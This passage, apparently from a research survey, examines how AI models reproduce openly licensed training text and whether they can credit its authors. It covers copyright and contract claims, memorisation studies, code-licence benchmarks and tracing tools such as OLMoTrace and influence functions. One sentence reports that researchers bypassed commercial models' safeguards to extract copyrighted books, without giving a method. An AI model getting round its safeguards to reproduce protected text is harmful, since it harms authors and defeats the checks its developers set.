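Companies usually respond that federal copyright law overrides the contract claim. The Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that only duplicate the rights it provides. That rule defeated Jacobsen's contract claim in 2009, after he had won his appeal on infringement. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit applied it against a lyrics website whose terms of service banned copying.

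An attribution condition is easier to defend than a ban on copying, because US copyright gives writers no general right to credit, so the condition asks for something extra. In 2022 a federal judge in California used similar reasoning to send a case against the television maker Vizio back to state court. The case concerned an open-source licence that required Vizio to share source code, which the judge found goes beyond what copyright provides. This result differed from Jacobsen's, so a contract claim over missing credit remains somewhat risky.

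The author must also show that the developer agreed to the licence. Under CC BY, anyone who exercises the licensed rights accepts its terms. But the licence does not apply where a copyright exception covers the use, so a developer with a good fair use defence probably has no CC BY contract to break. The MIT licence has no clause about exceptions, but a developer could still argue that it relied on fair use all along and never accepted the licence.

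GitHub may also have permission through its terms of service, which people who upload code accept. At the time of the lawsuit, those terms let GitHub store, copy and analyse users' code to run the service, but did not let it sell the code. A court may have to decide whether Copilot is part of that service or a product made from other people's code. This dispute arises only for companies that host the work they train on, so OpenAI could not simply rely on GitHub's agreement with its users.

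Even a programmer who wins may receive very little money, because contract damages compensate for losses and the loss from a missing credit is hard to value. A judge could order the company to include the notices in future, but the company would then need a way to recognise the code each time its model reproduced it.

### The right to be named

Outside the United States, authors may be able to demand credit without relying on their licence. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires member countries to let authors claim authorship of their works, even after they have sold the economic rights. Lawyers call this a moral right, and each country decides how authors can enforce it.

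Section 13 of Germany's Copyright Act gives authors the right to recognition of their authorship and lets them decide whether their name appears on the work. CC BY 4.0 leaves most of this right intact. Under the licence, the author agrees not to assert moral rights, but only as far as necessary for others to use the work as licensed, and users can do everything CC BY permits while naming the author.

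This would give a German writer a second argument if an assistant reproduced their CC BY article without naming them, but not if it only restated the article's facts. It is also hard to apply to private training copies, because they have no readers to see the writer's name.

German courts can order a company to stop using a work without proper credit, but they may award little money for the omission. In 2014 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne ruled on a broadcaster that had cropped the photographer's name out of a Creative Commons picture. It ordered the broadcaster to stop but awarded nothing for the missing credit. German judges often double the normal licence fee when a photographer's name is missing, but the normal fee for this use was zero.

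Writers in the United States have no equivalent right. When the country joined the Berne Convention in 1989, Congress decided existing laws were largely sufficient. A year later it gave visual artists a right to be named on certain original works and limited editions, but left out books, articles and software. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court stopped authors from using federal trademark law to demand credit for the ideas and expression in a product.

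In 2019, the U.S. Copyright Office suggested that Congress let authors sue anyone who knowingly removed copyright management information to conceal who wrote a work, without having to prove that the removal was connected to an infringement. That would help an author whose name a developer deliberately deleted from a dataset. It would do little for the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub*, because the proposal, like the existing law, applies only if someone removed the name.

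## Measurements of how often models reproduce their training text

Authors have the strongest case, whichever claim they bring, when a model has repeated their words. Some researchers give a model the beginning of a training text to see what it can reproduce, a test that matters most when the model's weights are published. Others search a model's answers to ordinary requests for copied passages, which shows what an assistant's users actually receive.

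### How the match length changes the result

The standard test of memorisation uses 100 consecutive tokens from a training text. The researcher gives the model the first 50, called the prefix, and has it continue by choosing the most probable token at each step. If the first 50 tokens the model generates are identical to the remaining 50 in the original, the passage counts as memorised.

Assistants usually choose tokens partly at random, so some researchers calculate how likely a model is to produce the original ending of a passage by multiplying the probabilities of the ending's tokens. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as memorised if this probability is at least 0.1 percent.

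If a model gives every correct token in a passage a probability of 90 percent, it will get the next 10 tokens right in 35 percent of attempts, the next 50 in 0.5 percent and the next 100 in 0.003 percent. Under the 0.1 percent rule, the passage counts as memorised at a match length of 10 or 50 tokens but not at 100. If the model changes one word in the middle of a 50-token ending, it fails an exact test, although any reader would recognise the passage.

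*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data. The model correctly completed 7.54 percent of the passages when the ending was 10 tokens long, but only 0.74 percent when it was 50. The paper also tested 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated after the training data ended, which the model could not have memorised. It still completed about 1.8 percent of the 10-token endings, so roughly a quarter of the apparent copying at that length could be the model predicting text it had not memorised. At 50 tokens, the rate for unseen passages was close to zero.

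Allowing small differences raises the count of reproduced sequences. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested the same model on sequences from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data. They compared exact matches with endings that differed from the original by up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens.

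| Test for a 50-token ending | Share of passages that pass |
|---|---|
| Most probable continuation, exact match | 0.61% |
| Most probable continuation, up to five changes | 1.62% |
| At least a 0.1% chance, exact match | 1.42% |
| At least a 0.1% chance, up to five changes | 2.57% |

On the same model and articles, the most lenient test finds four times as much memorised text as the strictest. All four tests give the model 50 tokens of the original, which few users do, so none of these figures measures the share of answers that contain copied text.

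### Why averages say little about one work

Licences and copyright attach to individual works, and memorisation varies greatly from one work to another. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books, using overlapping passages that started every ten characters. Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, but it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

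About 91 percent of the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* fell in passages that the same model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts, and 43 percent fell in passages it would reproduce at least half the time. Both figures were below 0.4 percent for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, a plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The Wikipedia rates above are also averages, so a model could reproduce a few articles almost in full even if its average rate is low.

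A model can also memorise a passage yet be unlikely ever to output it. In their July 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author that Llama 3.1 could not have seen. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any original passage in the newer book. The 70B model had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent could realistically be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts. At the highest such threshold they calculated for any of their books, a passage that barely qualified as memorised would take several times the age of the universe to appear, even at a thousand attempts per second.

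An assistant will almost certainly never owe credit for showing a user a passage it is extremely unlikely to generate. Publishing the model's weights could still require attribution if a court treats memorised text as a copy, whether or not anyone can retrieve it.

### Copying in ordinary use

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for everyday writing such as letters, tutorials and film reviews. They did not know what the companies had trained on, so they searched ten terabytes of web text for matches of at least 50 characters. Between 7 and 15 percent of the models' writing fell within such matches, depending on the model. The average for encyclopedia articles was over 27 percent. The researchers found similar rates in two public collections of real conversations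 with older models.

Fifty characters is only about eight words. Some of the matches were distinctive, but others were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". People use stock phrases too, so the researchers compared the models with human writers on three of the tasks. The typical human text contained no match, while the typical model text usually contained some. The main exception was film reviews, where a few people had copied other people's reviews in full.

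Only about 2.5 percent of the models' texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus produced one of the longest matches, a 1,170-character passage from a Wikipedia article about black holes. That passage is longer than the river paragraph and would raise the same question of credit. The models also repeated quotations from news interviews and films, sometimes attributing them to the wrong speaker or to no one.

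The largest count from a commercial product comes from the lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the company's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the news plaintiffs' articles and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, a rate of 0.00012 percent. The plaintiffs' experts found similar or lower rates, and the longest copies identified were 29 and 43 words. OpenAI puts the rate for the author plaintiffs' books at no more than 0.00007 percent, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

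OpenAI's figure is far lower than the rates in Aerni and colleagues' 2024 study partly because OpenAI's expert counted only conversations that copied from a particular set of articles. The 2024 study measured the share of text that matched anything on a large part of the web, including short phrases. Finding out how often ChatGPT repeats Wikipedia would require searching the conversations again for Wikipedia's text.

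In a July motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample, accusing the company of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and replacing millions of those they had requested. OpenAI also at some point added a filter to block copied books and news articles, so a low rate of reproduction in later conversations might partly reflect the filter, which may not cover openly licensed text. In March a judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million conversations from before the filter was added, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

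Deliberate attempts to extract training text can recover much more of it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers bypassed commercial models' safeguards and extracted substantial parts of copyrighted books.

### Copied code and the licence a model names

*The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) describes early complaints that Copilot copied code and gave the wrong author and licence for it. In their 2024 study of everyday writing, Aerni and colleagues found code in six of the nine longest copied passages they examined, although none of their tasks was explicitly about programming.

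*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that copy code can also name its licence. The researchers collected 4,187 Python functions from widely reused files that state their licence at the top. They gave 14 models the opening and description of each function and asked for the rest. An output counted as a copy if it scored above 0.6 for text similarity to the original and shared at least one identical comment with it. The original also had to be longer than ten lines and fairly complex. This standard produced no false alarms when tested on 10,000 functions that one model had never seen.

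Of the three best coding models in the test, GPT-4o copied 1.12 percent of the functions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied 2.01 percent and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 copied 0.88 percent. These rates may be higher than the rates for code in general, because the researchers chose functions that appear in many projects.

When asked for the licence, GPT-4o named the right one for 74 percent of the functions it had copied, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 named the right one for none. The models did worst on copyleft licences, which, like ShareAlike, require adaptations to keep the same terms. Together they copied 25 functions under copyleft licences and named the right licence for two, with both correct answers coming from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

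Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies filter out answers saying that code was copied from copyleft sources. The models may also have been guessing. Of the benchmark's functions under permissive licences, 84 percent use Apache 2.0. A model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would therefore score 84 percent on these functions, close to GPT-4o's 85 percent, and would get every copyleft licence wrong, as GPT-4o did.

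The benchmark measures only whether a model names the right licence, which would not be enough to satisfy most of these licences. The programmer would still need to find out whose copyright notice to include.

LiCoEval covers only single Python functions and the models of 2024. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) found that ChatGPT's code closely resembled copyleft code in at most 3.35 percent of cases. Giving ChatGPT more of the surrounding code made a close resemblance more likely. This is a concern for programmers who use an assistant inside an existing project, where it may have a lot of that context.

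### Repetition, model size and widely copied text

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training sequences, and lists duplication among the known causes. Each time a passage recurs in the training data, training pushes the weights towards the same next words.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in 2022 that removing duplicates from the training data made models produce memorised text about a tenth as often. But a program that deletes extra copies of a Wikipedia article may still keep a school essay or news story that quotes a paragraph from it. To measure such effects precisely, researchers need to know everything a model was trained on. *Hubble* (2025) introduced a set of models for this purpose, published with all their training data and code.

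Larger models generally memorise more. Counting near-exact matches, Cooper and colleagues could extract 240 passages of *The Great Gatsby* from the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and 4,324 from the 70-billion version. But at the 50 percent threshold, Pythia 12B had memorised slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

Models are especially likely to memorise Wikipedia because its licence allows people to repost it and some developers deliberately repeat it in training. Reposted copies also make it harder to tell where a model learned a passage. Cooper and colleagues saw the same difficulty with Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. It could still complete parts of one such book, but these were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible, which it had probably learned elsewhere. A reader who recognises that a sentence in an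 answer originated in Wikipedia can still credit Wikipedia, wherever the model learned it.

Standard notices are copied even more widely. In the same study, Llama 3.1 70B could complete the copyright notice of a novel published after its training ended, because publishers use nearly identical wording. Licence headers in code are similar. A model that writes a perfect Apache header above a function could have learned the wording from thousands of unrelated files, without learning that the function is under Apache 2.0 or whom to credit for it.

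### What the tests miss

Almost none of these measurements detect close paraphrase. Even the loosest test on Wikipedia allowed only five changes in 50 tokens, so it would probably miss a sentence-by-sentence rewording of the river paragraph.

When Aerni and colleagues told Llama 3.1 models not to reproduce existing text, the share of matching text fell from about 16 to 6 percent. Some of the remaining matches were still 600 to 700 characters long, about the length of the river paragraph. The drop is hard to interpret because the measurement cannot distinguish new explanations from reworded copies.

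Similarity scores for code have the same problem. LiCoEval's standard excluded a 27-line function with a similarity score of 0.88 because it shared no comments with the original and had too few branches. *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (2026) found that counting the edits between two programs was a poor way to detect code paraphrased by a language model, and that measures based on the number of shared fragments worked much better. A low score may therefore depend more on the measure used than on whether the code is independent.

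The tests can also overstate how often credit is due, because they count stock phrases, passages from out-of-copyright books and facts with only one natural wording, none of which requires credit. Their rates therefore cannot be converted into a number of missing credits. None of these studies estimates how often models closely paraphrase openly licensed text.

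## Theory and experiments on tracing an output to its training sources

When a model repeats a passage, anyone who wants to credit the author must first find its source. Some researchers train models to name their sources as they write. Others trace an answer afterward, by matching its text against the training data or estimating which training examples influenced it. In its March 2026 brief, Creative Commons recommends reading about OLMoTrace, which matches text, and AirRep, which estimates influence.

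### Searching trillions of tokens

Search engines for exact text sort the training data in advance because reading all of it for every answer would be far too slow. They often use a suffix array, which lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there.

Suppose the entire dataset is "the river rose and the river fell", with its words numbered 1 to 7. Sorting these positions alphabetically by the text that starts at each one gives the list 4, 7, 6, 2, 3, 5, 1. Position 4 comes first because its text is "and the river fell", followed by position 7, "fell". The phrase "the river" starts at positions 5 and 1, which are next to each other at the end of the list. This works for any phrase, because texts with the same opening words always sort together. A program can find them the way people find a word in a dictionary, by opening the list in the middle and ignoring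 the half that cannot contain the phrase. Each step halves the search, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for datasets totaling 5 trillion tokens. The index takes 7 bytes per token, about three and a half times the space of the tokens alone. It can stay on disk, and counting a phrase of any length in 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

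*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extended this engine to compare a model's answers with its full training data. The tool works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The data for the 32-billion-weight version contains 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

For each token of the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of text starting there that also appears in the training data. It does this with one search per token, looking up the whole remainder of the answer in a sorted list of the training text. The remainder almost never occurs in the data, so the search finds the place where it would belong. One of the two entries next to that place must share the longest opening with the remainder, so OLMoTrace compares only those two. It then discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

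Most of the remaining matches are ordinary phrases. To find the more distinctive ones, the program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These matches tend to be long or to contain rare words. The program fetches up to ten documents for each match, then ranks all the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. In a test on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds per answer.

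A company that keeps its training data secret could run the same search internally, and it can no longer say that the data is too large to search. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made storage less of an obstacle by cutting the index to 44 percent of the size of the text. The index stores the text in compressed form with only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, and the program works out the missing entries when it needs them. Xu, Liu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine. They estimate that all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days, or 19 hours on 1,500 machines. Searches are slower than with a full suffix array. Counting the occurrences of a 1,000-character passage in the largest dataset took 25 seconds, which is too slow for a live chat but fast enough for checking an author's complaint.

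### From a match to an author

OLMoTrace is designed for people who are curious about where a model learned something, and some of its design choices make it less useful for licence credit. A match cannot continue past a full stop or a line break, so a recited 120-word paragraph would show up as separate sentences. If more than ten documents contain a sentence, the program picks ten at random. The original article may not be among them, which is a particular problem for Wikipedia because so many sites repost it.

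An early version of the tool ignored any match that appeared more than ten times in the training data. Liu and colleagues removed that rule because many documents have more than ten copies there. The rule would have made the tool miss some of the passages that models are most likely to memorise.

For most web documents, users can open the full record and find the address of the original page, where they may be able to look up the author and licence. But that page may not be the right one to credit. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The fan had probably borrowed the line, which is best known from the first *Hobbit* film. In another example, the model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found the same words in several documents, none of which needs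 credit for a plain fact.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or citations for it. They also had GPT-4o judge whether the documents were relevant to the conversation, and it rated the top document relevant in 63 percent of cases. That is a reasonable score for a reading tool, but a document on the same subject can still be by the wrong author.

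Small changes of wording cause a different kind of failure. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves short fragments that many files share. The tool did well on excerpts of 7 tokens, but on excerpts longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. Attribution matters more for these longer excerpts because they are more likely to contain protected expression.

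Developers could fix some of these problems with ordinary engineering, such as joining neighbouring sentences into one match, listing copies by date, and storing each document's author and licence beside its text. Infini-gram mini already indexes such information along with each document's text. None of these changes would recover a name that the developer deleted before building the index, or find a passage that the model had thoroughly reworded.

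### How Copilot links code to licences

GitHub's Copilot already shows licences for public code that matches its suggestions. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company introduced a filter that June to block any suggestion that matched at least 150 characters of public code, ignoring spaces. The filter prevents some copying but doesn't credit anyone. GitHub (2023) then announced code referencing, which allows matching suggestions and lists the repositories that contain the same code, with their licences.

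Copilot compares about 150 characters of code, made up of the suggestion and the code around it, with an index of every public repository on GitHub. Because suggestions appear while a programmer types, GitHub's engineers allowed only 10 to 20 milliseconds for the search. When GitHub released the feature to everyone, it announced that Microsoft also offers the search to the makers of other AI tools.

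GitHub shows programmers what a reference looks like with FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in printing numbers and replacing some with words. When a programmer accepts Copilot's version, the log lists the address of each matching file and the name of its licence. In one example, the first file has no licence that GitHub could identify and the second is under the MIT licence. In another, one file is under the GPL, a copyleft licence.

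The programmer still has to decide whom to credit, if anyone. FizzBuzz is probably too simple to need credit, but the same uncertainty arises with more original code. GitHub found that matching code often appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, sometimes under conflicting licences. A repository's owner may not have written the code in it. GitHub cites research that up to 11 percent of Java repositories may contain code resembling answers on the programming site Stack Overflow, mostly without attribution. If someone copied a GPL function into an MIT project, the MIT label in Copilot's log would be wrong.

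In 2022 GitHub planned to let programmers sort matches by date, which would help them find the earliest copy. The log entries in its current documentation include neither the matching code's publication date nor its copyright notice, so a programmer who wants to comply with the MIT licence must open the file and look for the notice.

Copilot also misses some copies. According to GitHub, it checks inline suggestions only after the programmer accepts them, and skips any that the programmer has altered. The index it searches leaves out private repositories and code on other sites, and GitHub updates it only every few months. In February 2026, GitHub extended the feature to an agent that writes code unattended (*Copilot coding agent supports code referencing*, 2026). The agent records matches in its session log but cannot block them, so a programmer who never reads the log may publish the code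 without the notice.

Copilot searches public code, not its models' training data, so a match doesn't prove that the model learned the code from the matching repository. This hardly matters to a programmer who wants to include the right notice, but it would matter in a lawsuit over whether the model's developer had copied a particular file.

### Removing one text and retraining

The leave-one-out effect of a training text is the change in how well a model predicts a given answer when the model is retrained without that text. Retraining a large model to measure this effect takes too much computation, so researchers use influence estimates to predict it.

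The experiment is easy with a toy model that learns a single number. Trained on 2, 4, 6 and 8, it predicts their mean, 5. Without the 8, it predicts 4, so the leave-one-out effect of the 8 is 1.

An influence function estimates this change without retraining. It calculates how fast the prediction would move if the 8 counted for slightly less, and assumes the prediction would keep moving at that rate until the 8 counted for nothing. The rate is (8 − 5)/4, which gives a change of 0.75. The estimate is too small because each further reduction in the 8's weight moves the mean a little more than the last. The error shrinks as the dataset grows, and with a million numbers it would be about one part in a million. Influence functions are inaccurate on language models for other reasons.

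With a language model, researchers usually measure the effect on the loss, a number that is high when the model finds a text improbable. The formula that Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use for the influence of a training text z on an answer q can be written as:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(z) is the finished model's loss on the training text z, and L(q) is its loss on the answer q. The symbol ∇ is the gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss would rise if each weight increased. H, the Hessian, is a table of how the slope of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Multiplying the gradient of L(z) by the inverse of this table, H⁻¹, gives an estimate of how much each weight would change, and in which direction, if z counted for less. Multiplying these changes by the matching entries in the gradient of L(q) and adding up the results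 gives a score for the expected effect on the answer. A large positive score means the answer would become less probable without z. Some papers put a minus sign in front because they measure the effect of adding a text instead of removing it.

In the toy model, if the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and each gradient is the prediction minus the number. The training number 8 has a gradient of 5 − 8 = −3. If the answer of interest is 9, its gradient is 5 − 9 = −4, and the score is (−4) × (−3) = 12. Dividing the score by 4, the number of training examples, gives an estimated rise in the loss of 3 if 8 is removed. The loss actually rises by 4.5, from 8 to 12.5. The training number 2 has a score of −12, which is negative because removing 2 would bring the prediction closer to 9.

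### Applying the formula to a language model

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three approaches. GradSim leaves out the Hessian and only checks whether two gradients point in a similar direction. K-FAC approximates the Hessian using much smaller tables for each layer. TrackStar estimates it from the correlations between gradients.

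*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to apply the formula to language models with at least 810 million weights. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used TrackStar to score all 365 million passages in their 8-billion-weight model's training data. They compressed the gradient of each passage to 65,536 numbers, but the index still took up 87 terabytes for a dataset of 160 billion tokens. At that rate, an index of OLMo's training data would take up about 2.5 petabytes, while the text index for the same data fits on 40 terabytes of disks.

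The formula also depends on assumptions that don't hold for language models. It requires the weights to be at the exact point where the training loss is lowest, but developers usually stop training before that. The standard corrections make the formula usable but also change what it estimates. The leave-one-out effect is unstable too, because training the same model twice with different random choices can give different results. It also doesn't capture the combined effect of several texts, such as many copies of the same article.

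*MAGIC* (2025) presents a newer method that follows the effect of each text through the whole training process instead of working only from the finished model. The method treats attribution as predicting how a model would behave if it were trained on different data. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), it predicts the effects of removing data almost perfectly. But tracing one answer takes about as much computation as training the model, so no company could afford to do it for every chat reply.

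### How accurate the estimates are

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains two ways researchers test influence estimates. Some retrain a model on different selections of data and check whether the estimates predicted the results. Others check whether the texts rated most influential include the ones known to support an answer.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed AirRep, a tool that learns from retraining experiments, in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*. They made 10,000 versions of a small language model, each fine-tuned (trained further) on a different selection of 1,000 examples, and recorded how well each version predicted other texts. They then trained a second model, AirRep, to predict which selections would help most with a given text. AirRep works from the texts alone, without calculating gradients.

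The test of AirRep compared its predicted ranking of 100 new selections of training data with the actual ranking after the language model was fine-tuned on each one. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, AirRep averaged 26.2 across four datasets, with scores from 15.1 to 46.1, while the best gradient method averaged 18.5. Once trained, AirRep also needed about 80 times less computation. This is clear progress, but a score of 26 would be a poor basis for deciding whom to credit for an answer. The test also covered only fine-tuning, whereas most openly licensed text enters a model during pretraining.

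*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on the same tasks and found that none was best at all of them. Earlier tests of fact tracing had favoured simple word searches because the supporting texts used the same words as the answer. *DATE-LM* therefore replaced names in the supporting texts, for instance Microsoft with Google, so that shared words would no longer identify the source. In the test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the word-search method BM25 found only 31.3 percent of the relevant texts in its top 50 results. The best gradient method found 62.6 percent, and comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, without using gradients, found 62.5 percent.

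In another test, which is more worrying for copyright, Jiao and colleagues mixed toxic examples into the training data and checked whether the methods could identify them as the source of a model's toxic behaviour. The methods often picked harmless examples written in a similar style, such as polite refusals of toxic requests. Copyright does not protect style, so a method that selects sources by style rather than content could credit someone whose expression the model never copied.

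Controlled tests from November 2026 by Sindlinger and colleagues address the question most directly. They trained pairs of small models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same collection minus the sentences that stated certain facts or used certain grammatical patterns. If only the first model learned a fact, the deleted sentences were probably the source. The researchers then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences.

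The methods mostly could not trace facts to their training sources. With the best method, 35 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences linked the right two names in one collection, and 26 percent in Wikipedia. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, many of the other sentences mentioned Paris or France but not both. Very short fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked highly, partly because of how the methods adjust for length. The methods did better on grammatical patterns, scoring up to 86 percent for sentences such as "There are few cars". The models were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so larger models may behave differently.

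Some of the sentences that seem wrong may have influenced the model. A model that has often seen the word Paris is more likely to write it, whatever the question. But other research also gives reason to doubt the scores. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the effects of actually changing the training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that, because methods disagree, someone acting in bad faith could choose the one that supports their claim. In a lawsuit, an author and a developer could each use a respectable method to support their own case.

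### A formal definition of credit

A developer could in principle use a training procedure that produces its own list of credits, guaranteed to omit nothing important, instead of estimating influence after training. Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024) define such a guarantee in *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* and use scientific papers under CC BY as one of their motivating examples. Their principle is that someone who does not credit a work should be able to produce the same result without having seen it.

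In their definition, a training procedure takes a set of examples and produces a model together with a list of the examples it credits. The procedure may be random, so the same data can lead to different models. Whenever the procedure leaves an example off the list, each possible result must be almost as likely as it would have been if the example had never been in the data. Two numbers, ε and δ, define "almost". The probability of any result in one case may be at most e^ε times its probability in the other, plus δ. If both numbers are zero, the probabilities must be identical.

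Under the strictest version, a rule that reports the largest of 2, 4, 6 and 8 needs to credit only the 8, because removing any other number leaves the result unchanged, while a rule that reports the mean would have to credit all four. Livni and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a program that separates two groups of points with the line that leaves the widest possible gap on each side. Only the points closest to the line determine its position, so the program needs to credit only those.

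The main theorem concerns tasks in which a program learns to sort things into two classes. Any such task that can be learned from a limited number of examples can also be learned with exact credit, with ε and δ both zero. The procedure credits few of the n examples, at most about d log n, where d measures how complicated the possible sorting rules are. The proof uses a variant of AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple rules into a good one.

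Livni and colleagues also studied a stricter definition that is much harder to satisfy, under which the choice of whom to credit must itself barely depend on any single example. Tasks that can be learned with differential privacy, a form of training that limits the effect of every example, need no credits. For all other tasks, the number of credits must grow at least in proportion to 1/α, where α is the error rate the user will accept. The procedure then needs roughly as many credited examples as it would take to learn the task from those examples alone.

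These theorems do not cover programs that write text. For a model with billions of weights, d would probably be so large that the limit of d log n would exceed the number of training texts and guarantee nothing. The list also covers the whole model, so a user would not learn which credited authors contributed to a particular answer.

Duplicates expose a weakness in the basic definition. If the data is 2, 4, 8 and 8, a rule that reports the largest number doesn't have to credit either 8, because removing one leaves the other. A model could recite a paragraph that appears on a thousand websites without having to credit any of them. Livni and colleagues point out that some procedures, including the support vector machine, offer a stronger guarantee that covers whole groups of uncredited examples. A rule with that guarantee would have to credit one of the 8s. But a model with it could still credit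 a website that had copied the paragraph instead of the person who wrote it.

Livni and colleagues say their definition only partly captures copyright. It is stricter than the licences in one respect, because it requires credit for any text that affects the result, even if the model took only facts from it.

### Influence and copied expression

The credit a licence requires depends on whose expression an answer repeats, and most influence research is not designed to measure that. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) states that the field's goal is to find causal influence rather than similar wording.

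Chang and colleagues showed how much the passages that state a fact can differ from the passages that influence a model's answer. They gave their 8-billion-weight model about 5,400 facts to complete, such as the country where a college is located. They used TrackStar, BM25 and Gecko (a search tool that compares the meaning of texts) to search the training data for the passages behind each fact, and checked how high each tool ranked a passage that stated it. Then they trained the model for one more step on each of the top ten passages and measured how much more probable the correct answer became.

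| Tool | Ranking of passages that state the fact (1 is best) | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11% |

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar found changed the model more than twice as much. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the ones TrackStar chose also had more effect than the sentences known to state the fact.

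Some of the influential passages have no obvious connection to the answer. The model correctly completed the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top passage was a short biography of a California professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. For the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country of origin, the top passage described a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model that knows little about a person may guess from associations, such as between names and nationalities. The professor's biography may well have helped with the guess, but few people would say its author deserves credit for a statement about a different man.

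The mismatch may shrink. Chang and colleagues found that as models grew and trained for longer, the most influential passages were more likely to state the fact. This would make influence estimates more useful for checking where a model learned something, but not much more useful for giving the credit that licences require, because nobody owes credit for a fact.

Even a perfect influence estimate would not show who wrote the text, which is what attribution requires. If an assistant recites a Wikipedia paragraph, the highest influence score might go to a school essay that quoted it, although the licence requires credit to Wikipedia's editors. A text match and a record of which copy came first are much more likely to identify those editors.

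Influence estimates could be more useful for close paraphrase, which exact matching misses. They could produce a shortlist of training texts, and a person or another program could then compare the expression in each with the answer. The extra computation may not be worthwhile, since Jiao and colleagues' simple comparison of internal representations found sources almost as well as the best gradient method.

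Leave-one-out experiments might matter in a dispute over whether any copying took place. Livni and colleagues quote the US Supreme Court's remark in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other have both produced original works. A developer could argue by analogy that its model would have written the same sentence without the author's text, and use such an experiment to test this. But removing only one copy would prove very little. The developer would have to remove every copy and quotation of the passage, retrain the model and show that it still produced the same words.

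Influence is a more natural measure for dividing money among the people whose writing made a model useful, because their facts, explanations and style may all have contributed to its usefulness. An open licence requires no such payment. A payment scheme would also need better estimates of influence than current ones, which Sindlinger and colleagues warn could lead to unfair compensation.

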